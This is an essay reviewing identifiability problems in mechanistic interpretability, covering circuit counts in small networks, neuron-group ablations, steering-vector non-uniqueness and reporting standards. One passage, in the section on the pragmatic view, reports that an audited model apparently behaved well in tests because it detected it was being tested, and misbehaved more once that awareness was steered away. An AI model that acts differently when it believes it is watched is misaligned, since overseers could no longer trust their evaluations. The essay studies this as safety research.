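A convincing label doesn't show that a direction is special. Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable features of sparse autoencoders span much the same subspace from run to run, also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any features recurred between runs, yet automatic descriptions of them could still predict well when they would be active.

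### Counting explanations in small networks

Rotation is only one source of ambiguity. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for others by listing every candidate explanation of some very small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They ran every circuit, meaning every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output, on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neuron's activations. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 536 each.

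They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looking for each in the network. An algorithm counted as a match only if forcing a gate to another value changed its output in the same way that the corresponding change to the neurons changed the network's output. Both algorithms passed, and together they had 159 perfect mappings from gates to neurons.

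The median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though Méloux and colleagues counted only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably overstate the problem for parameter decomposition. Two circuits that differ by one superfluous connection count as different explanations, and a circuit passes if it gives the right output on a few kinds of input. In parameter decomposition, the parts must also sum to the weights, and the unneeded ones must be removable in any combination. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute up to four gates at once, consistent with the general rule that more varied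 use leaves fewer alternatives.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't guarantee a unique one. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on similar networks, found only a weak correlation between uniqueness and training methods that encourage sparsity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either neuron alone is enough to reproduce every output, so there are two explanations, both as small as possible. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no preference for simplicity that treats the two neurons alike can choose between the explanations.

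VPD's removal requirement would not settle this case either, because A and B are duplicates and we can remove either one. Forcing a neuron to a value it would not normally have does settle it. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output to 1, which an explanation containing only B cannot predict. Of the possible explanations, only the one with both neurons predicts all such changes. So when mechanisms are redundant, tests that only remove parts may be too weak, and activating parts on inputs where they are normally inactive can add information.

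### Groups of neurons in language models

In a Goodfire essay on neurons, the language model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but it answers "Simba" when 18 specific neurons are removed. Removing 18 random neurons has little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asks how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary, and whether other neurons could have the same effect. The study uses groups of 12 neurons in smaller models because all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons can be tested.

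In the first experiment, a small Qwen3 model answered questions about capital cities. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. This comparison does not show whether the selected neurons carry information about a particular capital. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals tests this, and it had almost no effect. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model relies on for these questions, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about a particular capital.

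The second experiment used questions with two steps, such as identifying the main character of *The Lion King* (Simba) and then that character's enemy. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from the first step alone. This made the model prefer the first step's answer in 10 of 11 questions for both Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, and in 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

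Two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer in 3 of 10 questions for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma, counting only questions where the full group worked. This was more common when the model's confidence was lower, which Yavuz measured by the margin between its scores for the right answer and the intermediate one. Such subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger margin.

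Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and describes the pattern as exploratory. The test itself may also produce part of the pattern. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, so two separate subsets could usually both change the answer only if the whole group's effect was at least about twice the margin. A small margin makes this more likely, even if the neurons are organised in the same way. The stronger result is that the full group was rarely necessary, so showing that a group changes an answer doesn't establish that the group is a unit.

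### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a layer's activations to change a model's behaviour, for instance to make it more polite. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that behaviour can't determine such a vector uniquely. For small changes, adding v to the activations changes the outputs by about Jv, where the matrix J holds the rate at which each output changes with each activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then v + v₀ has about the same effect as v. The algebra is correct, but J varies from prompt to prompt, so the two vectors are indistinguishable by behaviour only if Jv₀ = 0 on every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath did not measure how many directions meet this condition.

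Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for formality, politeness and humour in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They computed each steering vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and scored the models' output mainly by counting marker words, such as formal and informal expressions. Adding the perpendicular vectors changed the scores by an average of only 0.08 standard deviations for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama. They conclude that very different vectors can steer a model equally well.

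But the control experiment undermines this conclusion. The random perpendicular vectors, used without the steering vector, scored 95 to 102 per cent as high as the steering vector. A random direction shouldn't make a text formal, polite or funny, so the scores probably barely measure the effect of steering.

They also compared the models' scores for the next token. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as v changed these scores by 49 to 90 per cent as much as replacing v with a random vector of that length. Replacing v is a change √2 times as large, because two unrelated vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart. A network equally sensitive to every direction would therefore give a ratio of 1/√2, or 71 per cent. The six published ratios average 70 per cent, so the experiment is weak evidence that steering vectors have many equivalents. Successful steering still doesn't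 show that a vector is unique, since no one has ruled out the alternatives.

### How much uniqueness to demand

Researchers disagree about how to respond to this ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating explanations as statistical estimates. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis that didn't correct for testing many brain regions at once found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

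Under this proposal, researchers first state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure errors. The best explanation e then minimises

L(e) = the average, over questions q, of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures the error. The explanation is identifiable if L has only one minimum, apart from symmetries that the researchers accept. If it has several, they should report all the equally good explanations instead of choosing one. They should also run the same analysis on networks that have learned nothing. In one of the paper's experiments, simple classifiers could predict a film review's sentiment from every layer of the language model BERT much better than by guessing. But statistically, they did no better than classifiers trained on copies of BERT with random weights.

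*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that better uncertainty estimates can't make an explanation unique. It was obvious which extra experiment would help in the network with neurons A and B, but in a large network with redundant mechanisms, nobody knows in advance which experiments would distinguish the explanations or how many explanations there are. Rotation is easier to handle because varying R gives every split of a block, and reporting the block's sum covers them all.

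Another proposal, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), focuses on the reasoning from results to claims and draws lessons from neuroscience. Silencing a particular brain region in a zebra finch immediately disrupts the bird's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so the immediate effect doesn't reveal what the silenced region itself does. Similarly, removing part of a network can show that the part matters without showing what it does.

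Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to establish separately whether a network uses a piece of information, what role each part plays and how the roles fit together. They also want researchers to treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis. Researchers would then look for what stays the same across training runs and networks, and change the unit if something else proves more stable.

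Sorting claims by whether they hold under every rotation R favors vague ones. "This block does something on these inputs" holds for every R but predicts almost nothing. To be useful, a claim about a block has to be specific enough to be proved wrong, for example by predicting how much removing the block will change the output on new inputs.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks have the same explanation, without choosing a single true one. They define two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the explanation. They then measure similarity by how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's. The score is near 1 if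 a network is no more similar to its own variants than to the other network, and 0 if it is always more similar to its own variants.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two count the numbers. With 100 networks per algorithm, scores were high between networks with the same algorithm. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting algorithms. Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies of the models' circuits.

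For pretrained models, however, the method requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit. If a network has many valid circuits, the answer may depend on which one the analyst starts with. The comparison also allows any linear map between activations, so it ignores rotation by design. It can suggest that a small model is a good substitute for a large one, but it can't identify the parts of either.

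The pragmatic view is that prediction and control are enough. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends judging methods by their results on proxy tasks, which stand in for a more important goal that researchers can't yet test directly. Its main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, apparently because it detected that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the vector from a single pair of prompts. They understood little about the mechanism and didn't need to know whether another vector would have worked as well.

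Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail on the real goal, and that this is itself a requirement of identifiability. In the Claude example, subtracting the vector might have reduced the model's awareness of being tested, or it might have caused misbehaviour as a side effect. Google DeepMind call telling these apart a core difficulty, and they warn that optimising too hard for a proxy can defeat its purpose. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of full understanding, arguing that it makes it much easier to work out what is going on.

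The pragmatic view is convincing when someone wants to control a model's behaviour on inputs similar to those already tested. Both splits of 2I work equally well for that purpose if the person editing the model measures the effect of each change. The view is least convincing for claims that a model lacks a harmful mechanism, because the model could pass every proxy task and still contain one that none of the tasks activates.

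### What a paper should report

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings. For example, a paper may say that a component "encodes" a concept after showing only that changing the component affects the output on average. Readers could judge such claims more easily if papers reported four things.

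Researchers should first state the assumptions behind a parameter decomposition, including the data, the number of subcomponents available, the strength of each penalty and the design of the function that predicts causal importance. They should also state how hard they searched for harmful combinations of removals, since a longer search may show that supposedly unneeded parts matter. If they tried other settings, they should say which components changed.

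Papers should also list the symmetries that remain. Within each matrix, an analyst can group subcomponents whose patterns of use are nearly proportional. For each group, the paper should give the sum, the rank, the read and write subspaces, and the effect of removing the whole group, but it should not label the individual directions. For the other subcomponents, the analyst can test Lovitz and Petrov's condition. If it holds, the decomposition of the masked matrices is unique, but the importances may still be wrong.

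Interpretability claims can also rest on repeated runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, recommends that papers on sparse autoencoders report the stability of features across random seeds alongside reconstruction error. Repeated runs should vary the data and settings as well as the seed, because Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes in either can lead to very different circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset.

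Papers should report the full distribution of similarities between runs, not only the average, and every term of each run's loss. For groups of subcomponents, they should compare the sums and subspaces and report how much overlap to expect by chance.

Finally, researchers should test their method on networks where they know the right answer. Some of these should have unique parts, like the five-feature network that SPD decomposed correctly. Others should have parts that no method can determine, like the identity matrix inside that network. For such parts, the right result is the same sum in every run, with a warning that the individual directions are arbitrary. A method that labels each direction as a mechanism fails this test even if it minimizes its loss.

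Networks with random weights are also useful for comparison, because they contain no learned mechanisms. If an analysis scores at least as well on b of B random networks as on the trained one, the probability of getting a score that good by chance is about (b + 1)/(B + 1). With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. Repeating the analysis 20 times takes little compute for a simple classifier, but VPD would require a complete new decomposition each time, so for now this test is most practical on small networks.
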